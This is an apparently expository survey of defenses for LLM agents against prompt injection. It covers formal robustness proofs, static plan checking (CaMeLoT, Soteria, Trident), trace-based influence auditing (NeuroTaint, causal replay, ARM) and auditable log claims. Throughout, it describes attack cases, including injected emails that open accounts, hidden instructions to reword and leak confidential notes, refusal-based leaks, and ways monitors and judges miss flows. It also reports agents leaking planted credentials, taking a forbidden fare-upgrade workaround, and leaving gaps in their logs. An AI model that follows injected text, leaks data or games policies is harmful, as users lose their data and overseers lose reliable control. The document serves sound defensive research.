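Reddy and Gujral recommend, among other measures, marking external text in the prompt and telling the model not to follow instructions inside the marks. Dongol proves that no reversible marking of this kind gives a guarantee that holds for every possible model, because a model could treat the marked text exactly as it would treat the same text unmarked. Marking helps only if the model does not follow instructions inside the marks, which an inspector would have to test separately.

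### One message that opens every account

An agent can pass both tests and still have a serious flaw, because each test may match it with a different run of the reference. Dongol therefore defines relative robustness, which requires relative integrity and, for every leak, reference runs with the same leak and the same trusted inputs and actions.

The difference matters when a language model checks passwords. In Dongol's example, a support desk holds a customer's order details and secret credential. The quarantined model receives the credential and an email, and decides whether the email contains the credential. If it does, the plan sends the order details. Otherwise, the plan sends a refusal.

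Suppose an attacker who does not know the credential sends an email saying they have already been verified, and the model accepts it. Relative security holds because the reference also reveals whether a guess is right. Relative integrity holds because a customer with the right credential would get the same reply. Relative robustness fails because the injected email works for every customer, whereas an email to the reference works only for the credential it contains. Dongol proves that the support desk satisfies relative robustness exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials.

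Dongol also tested this on recorded attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts that tell a model to grant access only to someone with a secret code. One short input that contained no actual code opened 43 of the 77 accounts on which it had been tried and whose prompts otherwise worked. The 43 accounts are therefore not a random sample. The game's accounts held no private data, so Dongol placed an invented secret record behind each one for the analysis.

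To fix this, the quarantined model can extract the credential from the email without seeing the correct one, and ordinary code can compare the two. The agent then passes the test no matter what the model answers, and it still serves honest customers if the model extracts their credentials correctly.

### What the proofs leave out

Claude Code, an AI programming tool, helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. The proofs are about simplified models. The model of EchoLeak, for example, contains one piece of private data and one email, and leaves out the filters that the attack evaded.

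The verdicts also differ in scope. The verdict on the labeled dual-LLM agent covers every answer the quarantined model could give, but only for one plan. The verdict on the calendar assistant covers only an injected request for the calendar.

Dongol excludes several situations that real agents may face:

- A model with tools may decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.
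- A tool's answer may depend on the request, as when the attacker runs a search engine and chooses the results after seeing the query.
- The agent may choose each call as it goes, as FIDES does, so there is no fixed plan for a reference to run.

CaMeL's retries cause a similar problem. A plan written after a failed attempt may depend on untrusted content, so a reference that starts with this plan would hide that influence.

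Both papers also assume that the planner is trustworthy, and the reference agent runs whatever plan it receives. In the banking tests described earlier, CaMeL twice wrote a plan with a branch for every tool because the user had asked it to follow a file's instructions. A reference agent running that plan would take the same branches as the tested agent if an attacker put instructions for them in the file. The comparison would therefore show no difference between the two agents, even though the plan gave the file's author too much control.

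## Checking a plan before it runs with CaMeLoT

Dongol's comparison takes the plan as given, so an inspector needs another way to find plans that allow too much. CaMeL's plan is a complete program, so ordinary software can check it before the agent reads any untrusted content. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that Nikolaou and colleagues introduced in September 2026, performs this check. CaMeL still applies its own policies at each tool call.

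Suppose an agent works for the team that watches a company's network for intrusions. Company policy requires approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network. The agent plans to investigate an alert in many steps and then isolate the computer, but its plan has no approval step. If the system only checks each call as it is made, the plan fails at the last step, when the company has already paid to run the earlier ones and may have to undo some of them. CaMeLoT can reject the plan before it has any side effects.

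Checking the whole plan also allows rules about sequences of calls. A policy applied to one call at a time can allow every step of a harmful sequence. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of several payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it.

### Two rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. CaMeLoT uses a version called computation tree logic (CTL), which represents a program's possible runs as a tree that branches wherever the program could continue in more than one way. AG *p* means *p* is true at every point of every run. AF *p* means every run eventually reaches a point where *p* is true.

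Take the rule that no message leaves after the agent reads a private file, unless the user approves:

AG((send ∧ file_read) ⇒ approved)

Here "send" is true at any step that sends a message. Each of the other two terms becomes true when its event happens and stays true afterward. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens.

A liveness property means that something good eventually happens. For example, the agent must eventually close every transaction it opens:

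AG(open ⇒ AF close)

No single call breaks this rule, so a monitor that watches the run can detect an open transaction only at the end, when there is no call left to refuse. A static check examines the program without running it, so it can follow every path to its end in advance.

Both formulas accept some plans that they appear to rule out. The first accepts an approval that the user gave before the agent read the file. It would require a later approval only if reading a private file reset "approved" to false. The second does not distinguish between transactions, so a plan that opens two and then closes one satisfies it. CaMeLoT's rule for incident tickets has the same form and the same gap.

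### From a program to a model

CaMeLoT checks a plan as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the plan in CaMeL's restricted Python.
2. CaMeLoT parses the plan and divides it into tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops.
3. It gives each value one of four labels, from most to least trusted: constants in the plan, values from the user's request, tool outputs and answers from the quarantined model. A value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels.
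4. It builds a finite-state machine, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them. Each state records the current tool call, which arguments are untrusted and which tools the plan has already called.
5. An existing program called nuXmv, a model checker, tests the relevant formulas against every path through this diagram.
6. If all the formulas hold, CaMeL runs the plan. Otherwise nuXmv returns a path that breaks a rule, and CaMeLoT describes this path to the privileged model and asks for a new plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out.

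For the plan that sends Bob's document, the diagram is a single line from the first call to the last. If the rule allows emails only to trusted recipients, the plan fails the check at its final step. The check happens before the agent opens the notes.

These repairs happen before any tool runs, so unlike CaMeL's retries, they do not expose the privileged model to untrusted content. But CaMeLoT treats constants in the plan as trusted, so the privileged model could satisfy the rule by making up an address for Bob. An inspector should check that every address or account number in a repaired plan appears in the user's request or another trusted source.

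The diagram leaves out the conditions of branches and loops, so the checker explores both branches of every conditional and, at every loop, both another round and an exit. This covers every path the real program could take, but also some it never would, so CaMeLoT can reject safe plans. This is especially likely with liveness rules, such as a rule that every open transaction must eventually close. If a plan closes a transaction after a loop, the diagram contains a run that never leaves the loop, and the rule fails unless an added assumption rules out endless loops.

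### Agreement with CaMeL and false rejections

Nikolaou and colleagues first tested how well a static check can replace CaMeL's run-time policies. They could fully express 22 of 28 policies for AgentDojo as formulas about trust. Most of the others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who may read a particular file. They then ran both systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks. They turned off repair, except to replace code that CaMeLoT does not support.

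| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan, and it did what the user wanted | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| The plan passed only with CaMeLoT's static check | 9 |
| The plan passed only with CaMeL's run-time policies | 7 |

The static check let through 9 of the 26 plans that CaMeL blocked, mostly because it doesn't have the lists of permitted readers. It also rejected 7 (14%) of the 49 plans that worked under CaMeL. Six of these were office tasks involving email, calendars and files. Many office tools return data that is only sometimes trusted, such as a calendar event that the user or someone else may have written, and CaMeLoT treats all such data as untrusted.

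A plan must pass both checks when CaMeLoT and CaMeL work together. Without repair, the combination would have completed 42 tasks, compared with 49 for CaMeL alone.

Nikolaou and colleagues give no running times for the checker. They argue that checking a plan takes far fewer resources than running it, and that a false rejection often leads to only one extra request to the privileged model. The speed of a similar tool supports the first point. *Agentproof* (2026), which checks the fixed workflow diagrams that developers draw for agents, reports times under a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes, far more than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo would need.

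### Which rules need a static check

The second experiment used the network security agent. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan, seven rules, and seven unsafe versions of the plan, each breaking one rule. The last column of the table lists the information a monitor would need to stop each unsafe plan during the run.

| Rule | Unsafe plan | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the affected computer before isolating it | Isolates it first | Earlier calls |
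| Request approval before drastic actions | Isolates without a request | Earlier calls |
| Isolate the computer | Never does so | The rest of the plan |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | Leaves one open | The rest of the plan |
| Do not isolate immediately after scanning attachments | Does so | The previous call |
| Open a ticket before drastic actions | Acts without a ticket | Earlier calls |
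| Do not block a network address from an untrusted source | Blocks one from the quarantined model | The argument's label |

CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only trust labels caught only the last. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking in advance, because a monitor that remembers earlier calls could have caught four of the other six. Agent-C, described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), enforces such rules about order while the model writes each call. Only the two liveness rules require knowledge of the rest of the plan.

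Safety rules cannot ensure that the agent completes the user's task, since an empty plan satisfies all of them, so CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model fills in one of ten templates, such as "every run must call this tool", and ordinary code turns the result into a formula. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In 20 further test cases, the derived rules accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one.

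One template limits the agent to the actions the user requested. It could reject a plan with a branch for every tool, like the two plans CaMeL wrote in the banking tests, but only if the request sets limits.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The approval rule requires only that the plan has called the approval tool, even if nobody has approved. The plan that Nikolaou and colleagues treat as safe requests approval and isolates the computer in the next line, without checking the answer. This is safe only if the tool stops the run when the team refuses. Adding a condition to the plan would not help CaMeLoT verify it, because the model omits conditions. A plan that isolates the computer only after approval is modeled the same way as one that isolates it only after refusal.

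Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, gives another example of a weak rule. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the rule requires both files to be gone afterward. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies this rule. The rule must also require all other files to remain.

The check also depends on correct descriptions of the tools. CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box with a name, arguments and a trust label for its output. Suppose a calendar tool emails an invitation to everyone it adds to an event. If the description omits this, a plan can read a private file, copy it into an event and still pass the rule about messages, because the modeled plan has no step that sends a message.

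*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes both conditions and tool behaviour in the check. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Soteria uses the automated verifier Dafny to work out which facts are established at each step of the plan. In an airline example, the agent may cancel a reservation only if an earlier check on the same reservation has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown. Dafny rejects a plan that skips this check or cancels regardless of its result. But Soteria accepts only plans without loops, and its guarantee depends on the contracts being accurate. If a tool's result contradicts its contract during a run, Soteria stops.

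Writing the rules is still difficult. He and colleagues needed a few hours to write them for each of three benchmarks, and they corrected some and added others after examining the results. Even the final rules may have gaps. In one test, an agent without safeguards upgraded a ticket to business class because the airline allows business-class cancellations. He and colleagues count this as a forbidden workaround, but their printed rule requires only that an earlier lookup show business class, so an agent could upgrade the ticket, look it up again, confirm that the customer has not flown and then cancel.

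Soteria also shows that verifying a plan may not be enough when another language model carries it out, because that model may depart from the plan. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 rule violations. Verification reduced this to 10, and reusable sub-plans brought it back up to 12. Only a run-time monitor that checked the same rules before every call reduced it to zero. CaMeL avoids this problem because an ordinary interpreter runs the plan.

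### When untrusted data selects the branch

A static check covers every branch in the plan, but it does not verify that the value selecting a branch is correct. Suppose the network security agent closes the ticket if an alert is a false alarm and isolates the computer otherwise. Both branches can satisfy the rules about tickets and approval, so an attacker who gets the quarantined model to label a real intrusion as a false alarm can keep the infected computer online without breaking either rule. A rule requiring isolation in every run would catch this, but it would also reject the plan's correct response to actual false alarms.

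CaMeLoT's labels do not show this influence either. Like CaMeL's NORMAL mode, CaMeLoT labels the recipient as trusted even when the notes determine whether it is Bob or Alice.

### Plans that must change

Some tasks cannot be fully planned at the start. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) describes an agent that requests sales figures from a web service and learns that the address it used no longer exists. A branch in the plan could handle this error, but no plan can list everything that might go wrong while an agent debugs a program. When the plan does not cover an error, the agent has to write a new one, which untrusted content can influence, as with CaMeL's retries.

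On the replanning benchmark by Li and colleagues, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models, while an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53%. Some of CaMeL's failure may come from the setup, since *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for these tasks.

CaMeLoT could check each new plan in the same way, but the check would have to start from the state where the previous plan ended. If "file_read" were reset to false, the new plan could send out a private file without approval. The checker would also have no record of a transaction the old plan had opened. Soteria, which writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, keeps one record of all calls for its monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents on average under Soteria, compared with 3.1 cents for an agent without safeguards.

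Even with the right starting state, the check shows only that the new plan follows the rules, not that the user would have wanted it. Trident therefore checks in advance what the agent is permitted to do, rather than the plan itself. Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email that a colleague forwarded. Before the agent reads it, a separate model writes a policy from the user's request and the company's rules, and ordinary code verifies that the policy stays within those rules. The policy might allow one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor in the company's records. The planning model can revise its plan as often as necessary, but a monitor checks every call against the policy.

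Trident also limits how many bits the planner learns from untrusted content, counted as in the earlier section on small values. Asking whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors sent it uses 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.6 bits. The budget β covers answers like these, and a second budget, σ, covers signals such as a refused call. With everything else fixed, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions.

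Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks in a new 45-task benchmark while under attack, depending on the model. The researchers set both budgets too high to take effect in these runs and tested smaller budgets by replaying the runs. The policy stops a payment to an account number that appears only in the email, but not an inflated bill, because the amount also comes from the email and the monitor accepts any amount up to the cap.

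## Reconstructing influence from execution traces

Developers have to build the checks described so far into an agent before it runs. Many agents have no labels and no fixed plan, and when one does something odd, an auditor has only its trace of recorded prompts, model answers and tool calls. Suppose such an agent read the meeting notes and two emails, then sent Bob's document to an unfamiliar address. The auditor wants to know which of those texts led to the call.

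With a complete trace, an auditor can immediately make a cautious estimate of what influenced each answer. Everything a model learns about the current task comes from its prompt, so the auditor can apply FIDES's rule after the run and treat each answer as influenced by the whole prompt. This works fairly well for a pipeline with a quarantined model, because a question to that model may contain only one document. An ordinary agent keeps everything in one conversation, so the rule counts the notes, both emails and anything else the agent has read as influences.

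*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that software can record directly that a call used a document. But no log, however detailed, shows whether the agent would have acted differently without the document, and neither does the order of events. An auditor has to establish this another way, for example by removing the document and running the agent again.

### What string matching misses

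The simplest method is to search each tool call for text that also appears in a source. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) planted made-up credentials, known as canaries, in files and databases, gave five models 147 ordinary tasks with no attacker involved, and searched later tool calls for the planted strings. On tasks that could be completed without the credentials, such as writing a summary or a script, 11.5% to 41.3% of runs still passed them on, depending on the model.

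A match on a long random string is strong evidence of influence, because a model is very unlikely to produce the string by chance. The lack of a match proves little, because a model can reword the information it passes on. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) describes an example in which a hidden instruction on a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but to reword it. The report gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating any phrase from the note.

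A text can also determine what an agent does without any of its words appearing in the tool call. The choice between Bob and Alice is a clear case, because the user typed both addresses and the email need not contain anything from the notes. Cai and colleagues illustrate the point with a search result that makes an agent send its research to an outside server. Their example is less clear because the server's address, as printed, appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a string search would find it.

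### How NeuroTaint audits a trace

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which they introduced in April 2026, to find all these kinds of influence. The auditor first lists the sources, meaning tools whose results an attacker could have written, and the sinks, meaning tools that can do damage. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and memory operations. For each call to a sink, it takes every source that could have reached the call and looks for evidence in this order:

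1. Exact marker: during the run, NeuroTaint adds a random string to each source's output. It then searches the call's arguments for that string.
2. Shared text: it finds the longest sequence that the source and an argument have in common and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of at least 0.15 counts as a match.
3. Similar meaning: a small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. For vectors *a* and *b*, the similarity is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The usual threshold is 0.60.
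4. Similar passage: NeuroTaint splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each one with the argument, so that a long page does not drown out one relevant paragraph.
5. Influence on the decision: if the other checks find nothing, a language model acts as a judge. It compares the agent's history with a copy in which a neutral placeholder replaces the source's text, and answers whether the agent would still have made the call.

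NeuroTaint also tracks information through the agent's memory. When the agent saves a text, NeuroTaint stores the text's source labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the text. In one test, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and uses it in a report on day 4. The restored labels connect the report to the original document, but NeuroTaint reports a flow only if one of the five checks also finds evidence.

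Several of these steps have weaknesses. NeuroTaint must add the marker during the run, so an auditor cannot use it on a trace that someone else has already recorded. The threshold for shared text is so low that, if the software counts characters, a 20-character ".com" email address would match any source containing a different ".com" address, because the ending makes up 20% of it. The judge checks one source at a time, so it can miss influence when two sources contain the same false information. If the notes and an email both listed Carol's address as Bob's, removing either one would leave the call unchanged.

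### The results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, information is supposed to flow from a source to a sink. In the rest, both appear in the trace, but the source should not influence the sink. The agents used GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted it as flagged if a detector flagged at least three runs. They compared NeuroTaint with a detector based on FIDES.

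| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES baseline flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through a marker or copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow through reworded text, including text from memory | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Flow through fragments of a longer source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Flow through a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No flow, but the source and the call share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, and the model could know the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
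| No flow, other cases | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 flows (6.5%) and raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without a flow (8%). The baseline missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms, so it flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one, barely distinguishing the two.

NeuroTaint's false alarms were concentrated in scenarios where the source and the call merely shared a topic, and it wrongly flagged all 14 of these. Such scenarios may be common in real work, since an agent that reads several documents about a project and then writes about it will produce similar text whichever document it relied on.

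The share of correct flags also depends on how common real flows are. On TaintBench, where half the scenarios contain a real flow, 92% of NeuroTaint's flags were correct. If only 1 run in 100 contained a flow, the same error rates would produce about 94 correct flags and 792 false ones in 10,000 runs.

Two details of the experiment make the error rates harder to interpret. First, the paper states that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60, but doesn't explain which scenarios these policies covered. If they covered the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint needed a closer match before flagging in exactly the cases where a flag would be wrong. Second, the correct answers are based on what each scenario was designed to do, even if the agent did something else. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model, NeuroTaint flagged only 54.7% of the intended flows.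 Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models stopping some attacks before the attacks reached a sink, in which case there was no flow to find.

A correctly flagged flow can be harmless, such as copying Bob's real address from the notes. Cai and colleagues therefore tested a second model that reviewed each flag and decided whether to block the action as unsafe. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, blocked 179 of the 187 correctly flagged flows and dismissed all 16 false alarms. This test was easier than a real audit, because the reviewer's instructions mentioned overlapping topics as a reason to dismiss a flag and included a rule to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data.

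The audit adds only 0.25 seconds per run on average, and questions to the judge average 457 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Real traces would require more tokens because the judge compares two versions of the agent's history. If each version had 50,000 tokens and the prompt contained both in full, a single question would need about 100,000.

### Is the comparison with FIDES fair?

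FIDES checks a tool call before it runs and refuses it if untrusted data may have influenced it, while NeuroTaint estimates afterward whether a source did influence the call. TaintBench counts an overly broad label as a false alarm, but FIDES accepts such labels so that it doesn't have to guess what happened inside the model. TaintBench also doesn't measure whether a system prevents harm. NeuroTaint would flag the email only after Bob's document had been sent.

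The baseline also seems weaker than FIDES itself. Cai and colleagues say it treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, and it missed 23 of the 40 flows through decisions. In FIDES, a model's proposed call inherits the label of the whole conversation. If an untrusted search result in the conversation led the agent to use a different tool, FIDES's policy would block the call, provided the operator had listed that tool as consequential. If FIDES had hidden the search result in a variable, the model would not have read the instruction in it.

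The baseline did poorly on memory for a similar reason. It found only 5 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents because it lost its labels when a session ended. In the design by Costa and colleagues, a tool that writes to stored data also updates that data's label, so the label can last as long as the storage does. A real deployment would need tools that do this.

The baseline flagged none of the 80 scenarios in four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It flagged many scenarios with and without flows in most other frameworks, so it probably wasn't connected properly to those four. Excluding them, it found 108 of 160 flows, or 67.5%.

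The two detectors performed almost identically on older benchmarks of unsafe agent behavior. On InjecAgent's basic version, NeuroTaint found 98.9% of the unsafe cases and the baseline found 98.5%. On 79 cases from ToolEmu, their scores were the same. The large difference appears only on TaintBench, partly because the older benchmarks do not require identifying where an action's content came from. NeuroTaint can also look for information revealed by the agent's choice of action, which FIDES's guarantee does not cover.

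### Asking a judge or running the agent again

NeuroTaint's last step predicts what the agent would have done without the suspicious input. One example in the paper describes querying the agent again with the suspicious email removed, but the prompt printed in the paper only asks a judge for its opinion. The judge also reports its confidence, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability, so a confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the judge is right nine times out of ten.

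*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, changes something there and reruns the agent from that point. Because models are partly random, it does this many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. For Bob's document, an auditor could continue the run 50 times with the original notes and 50 times with a neutral version. If the document went to the unfamiliar address in 40 runs with the original notes and in none with the neutral version, the notes would almost certainly have contributed to the theft.

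Shah cites a benchmark on which the best language-model judges correctly named the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. This figure is not an estimate of the accuracy of NeuroTaint's judge, which has the easier task of deciding whether one source mattered to one call. The evidence for the replay method is also thin, since Shah tested its estimates on two small artificial systems with known answers. The method does not cover tools with real effects, so an auditor would need a simulated mail server to avoid sending the document another 40 times.

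A replay must also start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this using a fixed program in place of the model, with tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved the state at 24 points in the program's runs and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the random number generator's position, and once they saved that too, every replay matched the original.

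Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed this fault. An auditor should first replay the original run unchanged and check that it matches the trace. With a hosted model, an exact match may be impossible because the provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt. In that case, the auditor has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

### When a refusal carries information

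An audit that follows only successful calls can miss information an agent gets from a refusal. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which an injected instruction makes an agent try something forbidden, then use an allowed call to pass on what the refusal revealed. Dongol's assumption of silent denials concerns what the attacker can see, but in this attack the agent receives the refusal and relays the information to the attacker.

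Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) checks each tool call against a provenance graph that includes refused calls. The graph has four types of node and four types of edge:

| Element | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Call (node) | A tool call |
| Data (node) | A result that a tool returned |
| Data field (node) | One part of a result, such as the address in a contact record |
| Denied action (node) | A refused call, with its arguments and the reason for the refusal |
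| DirectOutput (edge) | Leads from a call to its result |
| InputTo (edge) | Leads from a result to a later call that uses it |
| FieldOf (edge) | Connects a field to the result that contains it |
| Counterfactual (edge) | Leads from a refused call to the next call |

In Chinaei's main example, an attacker wants to know whether a computer has a certain password file:

1. A hidden instruction makes the agent try to read the file. ARM refuses because the file is on a protected list, and adds a denied-action node to the graph.
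2. The agent receives the error "permission denied" rather than "file not found", so it can infer that the file exists.
3. The agent proposes an email that states this. ARM adds a call node for the email and a Counterfactual edge from the refused read. It adds no InputTo edge, because no tool returned the email's text.
4. ARM looks for the least trusted data that led to the email. It finds no data at all, so the email receives the highest trust level.
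5. ARM then looks for a path to the email that includes a Counterfactual edge. It finds one and refuses the email.

A graph of successful calls would look the same whether or not the user had requested this email. One refusal reveals little, but twenty attempts, each refused or allowed, can reveal up to 20 bits, as with CaMeL's retries. An auditor therefore needs to record each refusal and the exact message the agent received, because the wording determines what the agent could learn.

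The Counterfactual edge records only that one call followed another. ARM does not test whether the agent would have acted differently without the refusal, so the edge can indicate influence where there was none or fail to capture it. For example, an agent that mistypes a file name, receives a refusal and then requests the correct file would be refused again. Chinaei also acknowledges that ARM can miss information that passes through several later calls. If a programmer follows the published pseudocode literally, each refusal creates another denied-action node, which makes ARM refuse the next call, and this repeats until the session ends.

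ARM also reconstructs only part of the data flow, because its algorithm takes the list of earlier results used in each call as an input. In an ordinary agent, a model has read everything and writes the arguments itself, so an auditor has to work out that list.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks, and it blocked each in under a millisecond. A simpler check that only looked for earlier occurrences of a value missed all three. The tests did not measure how often ARM blocks legitimate calls. Chinaei argues that FIDES would miss the password-file attack too, because no protected data reaches the email. But the agent must read the hidden instruction for the attack to work, and if reading it makes the conversation untrusted, FIDES's policy on consequential calls would block the email even without tracking the refusal.

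### Inferred and enforced provenance

Wang and colleagues distinguish links that software recorded, links that someone inferred later and links that the agent itself reported. Labels from an interpreter add links that follow from fixed rules. For compliance, the difference determines what an operator can claim about Bob's document:

| Basis for the link | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
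| Recorded event | The agent read the notes and later sent an email | Both events happened |
| Interpreter's rules | The recipient's label lists only the notes as a source | The program copied no text from other sources into the address |
| Later inference | A judge answers that the agent would not have sent the email without the notes | The notes probably influenced the call |
| Agent's own report | The model's reasoning mentions that Bob asked for the document | The model wrote this explanation |

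The claim in the second row depends on correct tool labels and a correct interpreter. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, treated untrusted values as trusted after inserting them into fixed text. But an auditor can find such a fault by comparing the code with the rules. The auditor can also recompute a label from the recorded plan and get the same result each time.

NeuroTaint can produce both false positives and false negatives, and its verdict can change with the judge, the prompt or the thresholds. *SafeFlow* (2026), which analyzes flows between several agents, similarly combines deterministic analysis with a graph that includes evidence produced by models. It reports that this evidence can differ between runs, so the analysis gives the same answer each time only if the graph stays the same. A deterministic rule can also be a guess, as is the rule behind ARM's edges.

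Another weakness is that the judge reads the same untrusted text as the agent, including the source under suspicion, so an attacker could add an instruction meant for the judge. None of TaintBench's 13 scenario types tests this. The 6.5% miss rate also comes from a fixed set of scenarios, and an attacker who knew the thresholds could look for wording that the detector misses.

If a company forbids payments to accounts that came from untrusted content, an interpreter can enforce the rule by refusing any payment with an untrusted recipient. A NeuroTaint report without flags would show only that the detector found nothing. For the report to be useful as evidence, the operator would have to state the judge, prompt and thresholds used, and measure the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates on traces from the same kind of agent. Wang and colleagues add that without a replay, an audit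 should not claim that a source caused an action.

A system can also combine inference with enforcement. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only those messages' labels. If the estimate leaves out an important message, the answer may be worse, but it cannot copy text from a message the model did not receive. Omitted messages could still affect the answer indirectly by influencing which messages the method keeps.

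## What an agent's logs can and cannot prove

NeuroTaint's verdicts, replays and recomputed labels depend on a complete and accurate trace. The harness around the model usually produces that trace, and the operator under inspection usually controls the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it.

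Logs can have gaps even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log was missing calls the model had made, though the rest of the log looked orderly.

### Making a claim checkable

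Suppose a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check this statement until it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict, fixed before anyone reads the records

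Zhao's rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a grant, which is a permission signed by an authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

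The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. Every outgoing email must pass through the gateway.

The claim is "contradicted" if there is at least one proven violation. It is "supported" if the auditor has evidence that no email is missing from the records and that every email met the policy. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

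### The omission lemma

Consider two possible histories. In *W*₀, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In *W*₁, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The two logs are identical:

log(*W*₀) = log(*W*₁) = {*a*, *b*}

A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in *W*₁, and "contradicted" would be wrong in *W*₀, so a sound rule (one that never returns a wrong verdict) must return "undecidable" in both. Zhao's lemma extends this to any set of records. If two possible histories leave the same records and the claim holds in only one of them, no sound rule that uses only those records can decide whether the claim holds.

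An operator cannot use an agent's log alone to prove that the agent broke no rule, even if it didn't, because the agent can leave out entire entries. Making the entries more detailed doesn't solve this.

Zhao derives three conditions for supporting a claim:

1. Coverage: the independent records must be able to reveal any violating action.
2. Authorization: if the policy requires a person to approve each action, an independent record must show that someone approved its specific arguments, such as the recipient.
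3. Completeness: the auditor must check that nothing is missing, separately from checking that nobody has altered the entries.

Even these conditions may not be enough. If the agent can also send email through a route that bypasses the gateway, the gateway's log could again be the same in both histories.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence. One recorded email is enough if the grant log is complete and contains no grant for it.

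### Three emails in one log, four in the other

Zhao constructed the following records to illustrate the method. The agent's log contains three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log contains four from the agent's account:

| Email | Agent's log | Gateway | Authorization server | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | Delivered | User approved this recipient and attachment beforehand | Met the policy |
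| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant | Delivered | Complete log, no grant | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant | Delivered | Log for that hour lost | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | Delivered | No matching grant | Undecidable |

The second email contradicts the claim about March. The chat confirmation does not count, because the agent's own interface wrote it and P-7 requires a grant from the server. The lost log may have contained a grant for the third email, so reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor cannot tell whether the fourth came from the agent or from a person using the same account, because the gateway did not record which program sent it.

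To reconcile the logs, the auditor compares them in both directions. Starting from the gateway's entries, the auditor looks for each delivery in the agent's log and finds that one is missing. Starting from the agent's entries, the auditor checks that each logged email really went out. If *A* is the set of emails in the agent's log and *G* is the set of deliveries, the two comparisons give

*G* − *A* = {fourth email} and *A* − *G* = ∅.

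An email in *A* − *G* would mean that either the agent's log had a false entry or the email failed before reaching the gateway. Comparing totals is not enough, because a log that left out the fourth email and included a made-up one would also contain four entries.

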